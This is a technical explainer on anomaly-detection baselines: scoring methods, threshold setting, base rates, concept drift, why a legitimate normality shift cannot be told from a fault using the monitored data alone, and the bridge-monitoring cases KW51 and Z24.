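# Updating anomaly-detection baselines after legitimate changes in operating conditions

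## How a detector learns what is normal

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that do not fit a system's normal behaviour. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, network operators to find intrusions, and engineers to find damage in machines and bridges. In most of these uses, software estimates normal behaviour from past data rather than following a definition written in advance. The resulting baseline consists of a learned description of normal behaviour and a threshold for how far an observation must depart from it to trigger an alarm.

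A baseline describes how a system behaved when the data was collected. The system may later undergo a legitimate change, meaning one that its operator intends or accepts. For example, a company may install a new software version, or a shop may open in a second country and see its night-time traffic double. After such a change, the old baseline can cause false alarms or make the detector miss real faults. Someone must then update the baseline, but a careless update can teach the detector to accept the faults it was meant to catch. How to update a baseline safely depends on how the detector built it.

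### Why detectors learn from normal data

Training a classifier on examples of faults and healthy behaviour seldom produces a good detector. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Anomalies are rare, so even a large data set holds few of them, and the data is usually unlabelled, so nobody knows which records they are. They also differ from one another, since anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, and the next fault may look nothing like the known ones. Producing more on purpose is mostly not an option, because it could mean wrecking an industrial machine. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes much the same obstacles in the wider problem of unfamiliar data, where the class of novel cases is often missing from the training data, thinly sampled or poorly defined.

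Normal data, by contrast, is plentiful, so novelty detection learns only from normal data and flags new observations that do not fit. Outlier detection looks for anomalies in data that already contains some. According to *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, an outlier detector has to assume that anomalies are scattered, because it looks for the densest regions of the training data and ignores the rest. Suppose a broken sensor reports zero four hundred times. If those zeros are in the training data, they form a dense group that an outlier detector can mistake for normal. A novelty detector trained on clean data with no readings near zero flags them however many there are.

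Supervised classification needs representative labelled examples of both normal and anomalous behaviour. Where an operator has them, Ruff and colleagues regard the task as ordinary classification and not as anomaly detection in the strict sense. A novelty detector learns a boundary around the normal data alone, whereas a classifier learns a boundary between two known groups and may place a new kind of fault on either side of it.

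Clean training data is partly an ideal. Ruff and colleagues consider data that is entirely and confidently normal to be rare in practice, and give the example of a machine that had already begun to degrade, unnoticed, while the data came in. They describe such contamination as a mixture:

P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻

Here P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the fraction of anomalies in the detector's training data. As η increases, the boundary around "normal" expands further to include the anomalies.

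Some authors use "anomaly" only for an observation from a different source than the normal data, "outlier" for a rare but normal case, and "novelty" for a case from a new region of an evolving normal distribution. In Ruff and colleagues' example of a detector that has learned what cats look like, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed of cat is an outlier, and a new breed is a novelty that requires updating the model. Essentially the same methods detect all three.

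### Five ways to score an observation

A detector gives each new observation an anomaly score, a number that rises as the observation fits the baseline less well. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) argued in *LOF* that for many purposes a score is more meaningful than a yes or no. It also lets an operator look at the worst cases first. A common grouping of scoring methods, which *JiRAIYA* (2026) takes from a 2014 review by Pimentel and colleagues, includes probabilistic, distance-based and reconstruction methods. The five methods below cover all three types.

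The simplest score measures how far a reading lies from the average. Take a web service that handles 100 requests a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and suppose that the counts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The baseline then consists of two numbers, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and the score of a reading x is its z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A minute with 130 requests scores (130 − 100) / 10 = 3. An operator who worries only about surges might set the alarm to go off above 130.

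Most systems report several measurements at once, and these tend to move together. Suppose that the processor load of the service rises and falls with the number of requests, with a correlation of 0.9. A minute in which both lie two standard deviations above average is just a busy minute. A minute in which requests are two standard deviations up and load is two standard deviations *down* is very odd, though each figure would pass on its own. The Mahalanobis distance D separates the two cases by taking the correlations into account:

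D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

In this formula x and μ are lists of measurements, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. D is about 2.1 for the busy minute and about 8.9 for the odd one. Ruff and colleagues note that computing this distance is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution in several dimensions and checking how probable the new point is under it. This assumes that normal data form a single elliptical cloud of points, densest in the middle. A service with quiet nights and busy days breaks that assumption because its mean falls between the two levels, so the best possible score goes to an amount of traffic that hardly ever occurs.

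Nearest-neighbour methods drop the assumption about shape. The detector keeps the training observations and measures how far a new one lies from the k closest of them. Plain distance causes trouble where some normal regions are crowded and others sparse, since a gap that is alarming in the first is ordinary in the second. The local outlier factor, the method of Breunig and colleagues, corrects for this in three steps:

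1. Find the k nearest neighbours of the new point and estimate the density around it, roughly as one divided by its average distance to them. (The full algorithm also smooths out very short distances.)
2. Estimate the density around each of those neighbours in the same way.
3. Divide the average density around the neighbours by the density around the point.

A score near 1 means that the data around a point is about as dense as the data around its neighbours. A point 5 units away from neighbours that are 1 unit apart scores about 5, while the same distance scores about 1 in a region where everything is 5 units apart. The user chooses k, and according to the scikit-learn documentation, 20 works well in general. The method assumes that normal observations have others like them nearby, at a similar density, and it works for both the quiet nights and the busy days. Its baseline is the stored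 data itself rather than a fitted formula.

Isolation forests, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, hardly describe normal behaviour at all. They measure how easy it is to fence a point off from the rest. To build one tree, the algorithm picks a measurement at random, picks a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample, and splits the data there. It then repeats this within each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A point in a crowd takes many splits to isolate and a remote one takes few. The score averages the number of splits h(x) over many trees:

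s(x) = 2^(−average h(x) / c(m))

The constant c(m) is the expected average path length for m observations, about 10.2 for m = 256. A point isolated after 4 splits on average scores 2^(−4/10.2), or about 0.76, while one isolated after the expected 10.2 scores 0.5. The method assumes that anomalies are few and lie apart from everything else. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that it detects geometrically isolated points within a sample, and remarked that its statistical properties had been little understood. The algorithm places all splits inside the range of the training data, which matters for novelty detection. If the busiest minute in training had 128 requests, new readings of 131 and 500 follow the same path through every tree and get the same score.

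With images, sound or hundreds of sensors, distances between raw measurements become less informative, and autoencoders are a common choice. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder e compresses an observation into a shorter code and the decoder d tries to rebuild the observation from it. Training adjusts both so as to make the average squared error on the training data small, usually with some added constraint, such as a code too short to copy everything. The error on a new observation is its anomaly score:

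score(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

An autoencoder learns regularities that let it compress normal data, and it is expected to rebuild anything else badly. The designer can train it to rebuild normal data well but can't ensure that it rebuilds anomalies badly. For example, if requests and bytes sent always rise in proportion, all normal minutes of traffic lie on a line, and a linear autoencoder can store each minute as a single number. A flood with ten times the normal requests and ten times the normal bytes lies on the same line, so the network rebuilds it perfectly and gives it an anomaly score of zero. Nonlinear networks are less predictable, but Ruff and colleagues warn that they too can reconstruct some anomalies well.

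None of these scores, applied to one observation at a time, takes account of order. In a log of events every entry can be ordinary and the sequence still wrong, for example when a program deletes a record before making the backup and not after. Next-event prediction learns how probable each event is given the ones before it, and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the score:

score(xₜ) = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

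A basic version needs only a table of counts. Suppose that in the training log "open record" occurs 1,000 times, and that "close record" follows 990 times and "delete record" once. The first continuation scores −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and the second −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. The score of a whole sequence is the sum of the scores along it. A neural network can replace the table and use more of the preceding events. For numerical readings, the usual score is the forecast error, the gap between the predicted and actual values. In *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, Burger (2025) also divides this error by an estimate of how variable readings are under current conditions. All these methods assume that the past makes the next step fairly predictable. They also have to assign some probability to events that never occurred in training. The choice is partly arbitrary,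 but a probability of zero would give the first use of a new feature an infinite score.

No method works best on all data. Ruff and colleagues compared nine methods on photographs of fifteen kinds of manufactured product, using a measure on which 100 means perfect separation of good and defective items and 50 is equivalent to guessing. A fitted normal distribution scored 93.9 on toothbrushes, compared with 49.4 for an autoencoder, but on bottles the autoencoder led by 95.0 to 78.9. The results depend on whether a method's assumptions about what is normal suit the data, and an operator with no examples of faults has little way to check this.

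### From a score to an alarm

The detector raises an alarm when an observation's score exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold usually starts with choosing a tolerable false alarm rate α, the share of normal observations that set off an alarm. The threshold is then the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of normal observations, the value that only a share α of them exceeds.

The web service's alarm at 130 requests corresponds to z = 3. A normally distributed reading exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations with probability 0.00135, so the false alarm rate is 0.135% and 130 is the 99.865% quantile. Three standard deviations is a convention of industrial quality control. *What are Control Charts?*, part of the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, calls the corresponding risk of about one in a thousand on each side purely arbitrary, a matter of how many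 needless investigations management will tolerate. The 0.135% rate also assumes a normal distribution. For rare events that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, the handbook puts the chance of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit at 0.009, several times as high.

Scores from an autoencoder or an isolation forest follow no textbook curve, and there the detector can read the quantile off the data. Burger's procedure divides the normal data in two. One part trains the model. The model then scores the n observations in the other part, and the threshold is the score with rank

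⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 observations and α = 1%, that is the 990th. Holding data back matters because a model tends to fit what it trained on better than anything new, which would put the threshold too low. The procedure needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It does need new normal observations to be interchangeable with the old ones, and that stops being true when normal behaviour moves.

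The threshold also determines what the detector misses. Suppose that a fault, say a client program stuck in a retry loop, adds 35 requests a minute. Readings during the fault then vary around 135, still with a standard deviation of 10, and the alarm at 130 lies half a standard deviation below their mean:

P(reading > 130 during the fault) = P(z > (130 − 135) / 10) = P(z > −0.5) ≈ 0.69

The detector catches 69% of faulty readings and misses the other 31%, which look like readings from an ordinary busy minute. A lower threshold would catch more of them but raise more false alarms.

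### Checking the data first, monitoring afterwards

Practitioners of statistical process control, the discipline that Walter Shewhart founded in the 1920s to keep factory output steady, have long considered where normal readings should come from and who should confirm that they are normal. Shewhart separated the ordinary variation of a stable process from variation that has a special, traceable cause. Practitioners work in two phases. *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) describes the first as a study of a fixed set of past data. The analyst plots the data, investigates unusual results, removes those that have a special cause, and estimates the mean, the spread and the control limits from the rest. In Phase II the limits stay fixed, and any new reading outside them triggers an investigation.

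*Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) observes that most research has been on Phase II, though Phase II depends on Phase I having gone well. Shewhart thought that "the most difficult job of all is to choose the sample" used to set the limits. Part of the difficulty is that an analyst needs a model of the process to judge whether the past data was stable, but needs stable data to fit the model. Jones-Farmer and colleagues admit that they have no clear roadmap for resolving this, but they insist that the sample should span enough time to show slow variation as well as fast. A baseline for the web service built from three weekday afternoons contains nothing about nights or weekends, however many readings it has.

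According to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025), the standard guideline is to collect 20 to 25 samples of four or five observations each from a steady period, but in practice most users just assume that the period was steady. Limits set from so little data also depend partly on chance, and *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that some of the resulting charts will alarm too often and others too rarely.

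If Phase I has gone well, the operator can estimate the workload from the false alarm rate. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α readings if the chance of a false alarm never exceeds α, whatever the earlier readings were. For the web service, α is 0.00135, which gives an average wait of at least about 741 minutes, so the operator can expect roughly two false alarms a day. If earlier readings do affect that chance, as they may when busy minutes come in runs, the guaranteed average wait falls to (1 + 1/α)/2 readings, here about 371 minutes.

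### How many of the alarms are real

Whether two false alarms a day are harmless depends on how many real alarms arrive with them. A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are real anomalies. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all readings that are faulty.

Suppose that one reading in 1,000 is faulty. A million readings then contain 1,000 faulty ones, of which the detector flags 69.1%, or about 691. They also contain 999,000 normal ones, of which it flags 0.135%, or about 1,349. Bayes' theorem puts the same calculation in one line:

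precision = (0.001 × 0.691) / (0.001 × 0.691 + 0.999 × 0.00135) ≈ 0.34

About one alarm in three is real, even though the detector flags only about one normal reading in 740. If only one reading in 10,000 were faulty, precision (the share of alarms that are real) would drop to about 5% with the same detector and threshold.

When anomalies are very rare, false alarms limit a detector's usefulness far more than missed detections do. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a plausible but hypothetical small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm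 rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusive records still has 58% of its alarms real. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even when every intrusive record is caught, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would by then have learned to ignore them.

The operator of the web service can increase precision by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more faults. The base rate in the table stays at one faulty reading in 1,000.

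| Alarm above | False alarm rate | False alarms | Faulty readings caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 requests | 2.3% | about 33 a day | 93% | 4% |
| 130 requests | 0.135% | about 2 a day | 69% | 34% |
| 140 requests | 0.003% | about 1 in 22 days | 31% | 91% |

The fourth column counts single readings, but many faults last longer than a minute. If the readings vary independently around 135, a three-minute fault has a 97% chance of setting off the alarm at least once with a threshold of 130, and a 67% chance with a threshold of 140. The stricter threshold therefore misses fewer lasting faults than one would expect from the table.

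## Why data alone cannot show that a change is legitimate

The web service's alarm at 130 requests a minute suits a service that normally handles 100. Suppose that a large new customer signs up and normal traffic rises to an average of 125, still with a standard deviation of 10. The alarm now lies only half a standard deviation above the mean:

P(normal reading > 130) = P(z > (130 − 125) / 10) = P(z > 0.5) ≈ 0.31

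The false alarm rate rises from 0.135% to 31%, or from about two false alarms a day to about 440. If one reading in 1,000 is still faulty, precision falls from 34% to about 0.3%.

A fall in traffic makes the detector miss faults instead. If normal traffic drops to 75, the fault that adds 35 requests brings readings up to only about 110, two standard deviations below the alarm:

P(reading > 130 during the fault) = P(z > (130 − 110) / 10) = P(z > 2) ≈ 0.02

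The detector now catches about 2% of faulty readings, down from 69%. A three-minute fault has a 7% chance of setting off the alarm at least once, down from 97%. False alarms fall to roughly one a century, so the operator may well think the detector has improved. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) names new patches, devices and protocols as possible causes of such changes in computer security, and warns of both false alarms and misses.

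In both cases the operator should update the baseline. But traffic would also average 125 if a client program got stuck in a milder retry loop that added 25 requests a minute, and the request counts could be identical. Updating the baseline then would make the detector treat the fault as normal.

### What a normality shift is

Researchers use the term concept drift for any change in the distribution that generates the data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, make this exact. Write D_t for the distribution that readings follow at time t. The process drifts if two moments S and T, picked at random, have some chance of falling under different distributions:

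P(D_S ≠ D_T) > 0

An equivalent condition is that readings and their time stamps are statistically dependent, so knowing when a reading arrived helps predict its value.

This definition covers an outbreak of faults as well as a change in healthy behaviour. Normality shift is narrower, and the mixture of normal and anomalous data that Ruff and colleagues use shows the difference once it has a time index:

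P_t = (1 − η_t) P_t⁺ + η_t P_t⁻

A normality shift is a change in P_t⁺, the distribution of normal data. The overall distribution, P_t, can also change because faults become more common (η_t rises) or because a new kind of fault appears (P_t⁻ changes). A single anomaly is one reading from P_t⁻ and does not change P_t⁺, η_t or P_t⁻. A lasting fault, such as a retry loop that nobody stops, raises η_t. At η_t = 1, the new data contain no healthy readings for comparison. The detector receives only readings from P_t, which do not show which term changed.

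*When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for valid normal cases that are new to a detector, including those missing from the training data because there was too little of it. Such cases can appear even if the system has not changed. Whether a new case is "valid" depends on what the operator wants from the system.

Much of the research on drift concerns supervised learning, where each observation x comes with a label y, such as "spam" or "not spam". The joint distribution then splits into two factors:

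P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Hinder and colleagues call a change in the first factor virtual drift and a change in the second real drift. For a spam filter, virtual drift occurs when more people write about tax in April, and real drift occurs when fraudsters start using a phrase that only banks used before. Because users label messages, the filter's owner can measure whether its error rate has risen. The operator of a novelty detector usually has no such labels. Han and colleagues care most about the second factor, which in their case is which observations count as normal. They concede that nobody can observe a change in it directly, so they compare the detector's scores before and after.

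### Abrupt, gradual and recurring shifts

Hinder and colleagues also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. An abrupt shift happens at one moment, for example when a new software version starts caching pages and traffic falls from 100 to 75 overnight.

Slower shifts can be incremental or gradual. In incremental drift, the distribution moves from old to new through intermediate stages, as when a customer base grows month by month. In gradual drift, data come from both distributions for a while, and the new one becomes more common, as when a company tries out a new backup routine on some nights, then on most, then on all. With a fixed threshold, the two kinds of drift produce different false alarm rates. Halfway through a move from 100 to 125, traffic averages 112.5 in either case, but the false alarm rate is 4% if every minute varies around 112.5 and about 15% if half the minutes vary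 around 100 and half around 125.

Recurring shifts bring back an earlier distribution. If a shop's traffic doubles every December, it needs its previous baseline again in January, and an operator who discarded that baseline will have to relearn it.

Real systems often change slowly over long periods. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) built the *AnoShift* benchmark from ten years of network traffic recorded for Kyoto University and found that the traffic's distribution changed from year to year.

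The form of a shift is weak evidence of its cause. A new release and a severed cable both cause abrupt shifts, and growth and wear both cause slow ones. A shift that recurs every summer may be a fault that appears only when a machine room gets hot.

### Two causes, one set of data

The difficulty with the new customer and the retry loop is a general one:

1. A detector has no input other than the data it monitors.
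2. A legitimate cause and a harmful cause can produce the same data.
3. Given the same data, a rule produces the same verdict, or the same chance of each verdict if it involves randomness.
4. So no rule that uses the data alone can tell the two causes apart in such a case.

Suppose a legitimate change and a harmful one produce the same readings, and let p be the probability that a rule classifies the change as legitimate based on those readings. The rule is wrong with probability p if the change is harmful and 1 − p if it is legitimate, so the two error rates always add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. A rule that accepts 90% of legitimate changes of this kind also accepts 90% of the harmful ones. Collecting more data doesn't help as long as both causes keep producing the same readings.

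The argument depends mostly on the second premise. *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a person without a mask is abnormal during a flu outbreak and normal at other times. The video is the same in both cases, so the paper's detector has the user define in words what is abnormal. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that anomalies can themselves be regarded as a shifted version of the normal data, so a detector has to react to one kind of shift and ignore another. The paper proposes relying on features that causally affect whether something is anomalous, but someone has to know or assume which features those are.

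Richer data is worth collecting because it reduces the number of ambiguous cases, but it does not eliminate them. A log that records the sender and content of each request would probably expose the retry loop, because one client would be sending the same request over and over. But a customer may also have a program that legitimately requests the same page every second, and the log would not show whether anyone had agreed to that. It is more dependable to consult information from outside the monitored data, such as a record of planned changes, in which case the argument's first premise no longer holds.

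Han and colleagues reach the same conclusion for security monitoring. They state that an anomaly detector cannot distinguish normal drift from a real anomaly, and they have analysts label a selection of the new observations.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a related formal result for detectors that learn from normal data only. Without restrictions on the normal and anomalous distributions, so many different pairs of them fit a given training sample that no single boundary works for all of them. Detection remains impossible in general even if normal and anomalous observations never overlap. It becomes possible under stronger assumptions, such as a gap of at least a fixed size between the two groups, or no overlap combined with a sufficiently smooth density for one of the two distributions.

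Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that detectors work in practice because real data has helpful properties of this sort. A legitimate change can remove those properties. Suppose normal traffic is about 100 and an operator assumes that anomalies lie well away from that level. If normal traffic then moves to 125, healthy readings fall where the operator expected only anomalies.

Several methods for classifiers claim to separate harmful shifts from benign ones without new labels, which may seem to contradict the argument above. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that the decision to raise an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful. *Failing Loudly* (2018) had pointed out that nobody can directly compute a model's error on new data without labels for it. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) gets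 around this by using estimated errors in place of true ones.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test, for pretrained classifiers that work on tables of data. The test briefly retrains part of the classifier to stay correct on a small labelled reference set while contradicting its own earlier predictions on the new, unlabelled batch. On familiar data these two goals conflict, and the loss on the reference set (a measure of error) stays high. On badly shifted data they hardly interfere, so the loss falls further, and an unusually low value triggers the alarm. Across 14 data sets the test matched or beat 15 others on harmful shifts and offered the best trade-off on benign ones, though its supporting proof covers only very severe shifts.

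These methods test whether a shift is harmful, meaning that a classifier gets more answers wrong, rather than whether it is legitimate. Nguyen and colleagues' test also uses reference labels, which a novelty detector does not have. The operator may also want to know about a shift that affects no predictions, such as an intruder copying customer records at night.

### What duration, breadth and density can show

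The argument rules out certainty in ambiguous cases, but data can still make one explanation more likely than another. Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, shows how much:

odds after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | legitimate) / P(data | harmful)

If a legitimate change and a fault are equally likely to produce the data, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A useful clue has a ratio well above or below 1. Suppose 80% of a company's past legitimate changes lasted more than a day, and 20% of its faults did. The ratio for a change that lasts more than a day is then 4, which turns even odds into odds of 4 to 1 that the change is legitimate, or a probability of 80%. The percentages have to come from past cases that someone investigated.

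Duration is the most obvious clue, since many faults are brief and most legitimate changes last. It is also very good at ruling out chance. If readings vary independently, the average of 60 of them has a standard deviation of 10 / √60, or about 1.3, so an hour that averages 125 lies some 19 standard deviations above the old mean. Such an hour shows that traffic has changed but not why, because a steady retry loop would give the same average as legitimate traffic, and a second hour of data would not help distinguish them. Faults can also last. Cracks in steel do not heal, and a fault that nobody notices can persist as long as a new customer stays. Some legitimate changes, such as a one-day sale, are brief. Waiting before accepting a change therefore filters out passing glitches, and how much more it achieves depends on how quickly someone finds and repairs faults.

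Another rule of thumb is that a new release changes every server at once, whereas a fault usually hits one. Suppose that each of 40 servers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 break down on the same day is 1 in 10¹²⁰, so a change in all of them must have a common cause. That cause may be a planned release or a bad configuration file that went out to every machine. Hinder and colleagues mention a degrading sensor, which can alter all the data collected from then on. A change in only one server is more informative, because a release that went to all 40 is a poor explanation for it.

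The rule of thumb that legitimate new behaviour forms a dense cluster, while anomalies are few and scattered, applies to new data the assumption that an outlier detector makes about its training data. Marteau (2020) notes in *Random Partitioning Forest for Point-Wise and Collective Anomaly Detection* that some anomalies also form clusters. Others are collective anomalies, groups of observations that may each look normal but are abnormal together, such as a flood of ordinary requests. Marteau's detector divides the space of possible observations into small cells, then divides each cell's share of the training data by its share of the new data. If a cell held 1% of the training data and now holds 20% of the new data, the ratio is 0.05, and a lower ratio means a more anomalous score. The detector therefore treats a suddenly crowded region as a sign of an anomaly, whereas the rule of thumb would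 treat it as legitimate.

COVID-19 misinformation is a large-scale example. *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal* (Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues, 2022) uses 25 months of Twitter posts to describe successive waves of false stories, such as the theory that 5G networks caused the pandemic. Each wave was new and quickly became abundant before the next replaced it. A detector that accepted every large new cluster would have accepted them all. Density does suggest that the observations share a mechanism, which reduces the work of checking, because a person who looks at a few members of the cluster may learn what produced thousands.

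One could also use the old baseline to select which new observations to learn from. Huang and colleagues update the model on new cases that it confidently scores as normal and limit what it learns from those with the worst scores. They report good results on 15 data sets with artificial normality shifts. The approach assumes that legitimate new data still resembles the old normal data more closely than faults do. This assumption can fail, as in the web service example. After traffic falls to 75, a typical healthy reading lies 2.5 standard deviations from the old mean of 100, while a typical faulty reading of 110 lies only one away. A detector that scores distance in both directions would rate the faulty reading as more normal.

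### The strengthening of bridge KW51

KW51 is a 115-metre steel railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium, with diagonal members that connect its deck to two arches. *Monitoring Railway Bridge KW51 Before, During, and After Retrofitting* (Maes and Lombaert, 2021) describes 15 months of monitoring, from October 2018 to January 2020. Sensors recorded vibration, strain, movement at the bearings, temperature and humidity. After damage was found, workers strengthened the connections at both ends of the diagonals between 15 May and 27 September 2019. The records cover about seven months before the work, the work itself and more than three months after it.

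From the vibrations, engineers can calculate the bridge's natural frequencies, the rates at which it tends to oscillate when something disturbs it. For the simplest vibrating object, with stiffness k and mass m, the frequency is

f = (1 / 2π) √(k / m)

A 4% change in stiffness shifts a natural frequency f by about 2% in the same direction. A bridge has many natural frequencies, and damage or repair in one place affects some more than others. KW51's natural frequencies also tend to rise in cold weather, so an analysis has to correct for temperature.

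*Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring through Conditional Covariances* (2026) reanalyses eight of these frequencies. Its baselines, learned from four months of data before the work, describe how the frequencies should behave at a given temperature and humidity. A version of the Mahalanobis distance measures how far each new set of frequencies departs from the baseline. The alarm threshold was the 99.9% or 99.5% quantile of these distances in the training data. Most of the five fitting methods produced few false alarms before the work and clearly detected the change after the work began. The most sensitive method, a random forest, gave its first alarm one to three days before the others, but it may also have produced more false alarms earlier.

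The paper counts the alarms after 15 May as true positives because it treats the strengthening as the abnormal condition to detect. It does the same with a load test on a concrete road bridge, where researchers added the masses on purpose. This is a reasonable way to test sensitivity, since nobody would damage a working railway bridge to obtain data. But a railway company that had ordered the repair and wanted alarms only for damage would call the same alarms false.

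Damage would affect the same measurements. *Damage identification for bridges using machine learning* (2024) used a computer model of KW51 to calculate its natural frequencies in nine states of partial failure. The frequencies changed in these simulations too, and changed most when the failure was in the middle of the arch.

The direction of the change could help distinguish repair from damage, because strengthening tends to raise natural frequencies and damage usually lowers them. The Mahalanobis distance does not show the direction because it squares the deviations, so a set of rises gets the same score as an equal set of falls. An engineer could see the direction by looking at the frequencies themselves, but it can be misleading. A seized bearing can stiffen a bridge and raise its frequencies, and extra ballast on the track can lower the bridge's frequencies without any damage.

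At least part of the KW51 baseline's "normal" period also probably shows a bridge with defective connections, because the damage that prompted the repair was there before the work began. A detector trained on that period gives low scores to the bridge that needed repair and high scores to the repaired one. An engineer could conclude from the alarms that the structure had changed in mid-May in a way that temperature and humidity did not explain. An engineer who also had the work schedule could then learn a new baseline from the data after 27 September, but one who had only the sensor data would have had to send an inspector.

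## Baselines that take operating conditions into account

The KW51 baselines took temperature and humidity into account, so an ordinary cold spell did not make them out of date. A baseline of this kind is conditional, meaning that it states what is normal given the current operating conditions. It describes P⁺(x | z), the distribution of normal readings x under conditions z, whereas the web service's baseline of 100 requests a minute describes only P⁺(x). The second distribution is an average of the first over all the conditions that occur:

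P⁺(x) = ∫ P⁺(x | z) P(z) dz

A hot summer changes P(z), how often each condition occurs, and so it shifts P⁺(x). But if the system still responds to each condition as it did before, P⁺(x | z) stays the same and the operator doesn't need to relearn it.

Engineers have developed many baselines that take operating conditions into account for structural health monitoring, the automated assessment of bridges and other structures from sensor data. Cross (2012) points out in *On Structural Health Monitoring in Changing Environmental and Operational Conditions* that no sensor measures damage directly. Engineers therefore measure something that damage affects, such as a natural frequency, but the weather usually affects it too.

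### Weather and damage at the Z24 bridge

The Z24 was a concrete road bridge over the A1 highway between Bern and Zurich, with a main span of 30 metres. It had no known structural problems, but workers demolished it at the end of 1998 because a new railway beside the highway required a longer side span. Before the demolition, researchers monitored the bridge for almost a year and then damaged it in stages. They lowered one of its piers, broke away concrete and finally cut some of the steel tendons that held the concrete in compression.

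Brincker, Andersen and Zhang (2002), in *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, give six natural frequencies for every stage. Three of them, in hertz, show the range of effects:

| State of the bridge | First | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any damage | 3.88 | 9.83 | 12.70 |
| Pier lowered by 40 mm | 3.86 | 9.77 | 12.46 |
| Pier lowered by 80 mm | 3.76 | 9.40 | 12.17 |
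| Pier lowered by 95 mm | 3.69 | 9.25 | 12.12 |
| Second reference measurement | 3.86 | 9.78 | 12.50 |
| After the last tendon cuts | 3.83 | 9.72 | 11.71 |

Lowering the pier by 95 mm reduced the first natural frequency by 4.9% and the third by 5.9%. After the tendon cuts, which came last, the first frequency was only 1.3% below its original value, but the fifth was 7.8% below. Brincker and colleagues explain that natural frequencies depend on a structure's stiffness, not its strength, so a bridge can become much weaker while some of its frequencies change little.

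The weather had a larger effect than the damage. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the change due to temperature at about 30% and that due to damage at about 7%, for air temperatures between −9 °C and 36 °C. The largest swings came in very cold weather. *A Nonlinear Manifold Strategy for SHM Approaches* (Dervilis, Antoniadou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the asphalt on the deck froze and stiffened the bridge. In its plot of four frequencies over the year, the frost is much easier to see than the start of the damage. A fixed threshold wide enough to allow a 30% swing would not have flagged any of the damaged states in the table.

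Brincker and colleagues could leave temperature out of their comparison because the damage tests took place during a short period of fairly steady weather. An operator who monitors a bridge all year has to account for temperature because the weather varies much more.

### Predicting the reading from measured conditions

If the bridge has a thermometer, the detector can predict each frequency from the temperature and monitor the residual, which is the gap between the actual reading and the prediction:

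r = x − m(z)

The engineer estimates m(z), the average normal reading under conditions z, by regression on healthy data. Peeters and De Roeck (2001) did this for the Z24 bridge, fitting models of frequency against temperature to data from when the bridge was healthy. They treated a new frequency outside a model's confidence interval as a sign that something other than temperature had probably affected it.

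In a simplified example, a bridge's first natural frequency is 4.00 Hz at 0 °C and falls by 0.01 Hz for each degree of warming, with random variation of 0.02 Hz (one standard deviation) around that line. Over a year with temperatures from 0 °C to 30 °C, healthy readings lie mostly between 3.70 and 4.00 Hz, so a detector that ignores temperature would not flag a reading of 3.75 Hz. At 10 °C, however, the predicted frequency is 3.90 Hz, and the same reading has a residual of −0.15 Hz, or 7.5 standard deviations below the prediction.

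The relationship between operating conditions and a real bridge's frequencies is seldom a straight line. On the KW51 bridge, frost in the ballast under the tracks sharply raises some frequencies. In *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM*, Wittenberg, Maes and colleagues (2026) fitted a flexible curve to one of these frequencies, and their model of the mean explained about 80% of the variation.

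Other bridges need more inputs. Cross used temperature, traffic load, wind speed and the strength of the deck's vibration to predict how far the deck of the Tamar suspension bridge in south-west England moved. A separate model of the bridge's first natural frequency also revealed a possible sensor fault. A large residual shows that the prediction was wrong, but an engineer still has to find out whether the structure, a sensor or a condition missing from the model is responsible.

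### When nobody has measured the conditions

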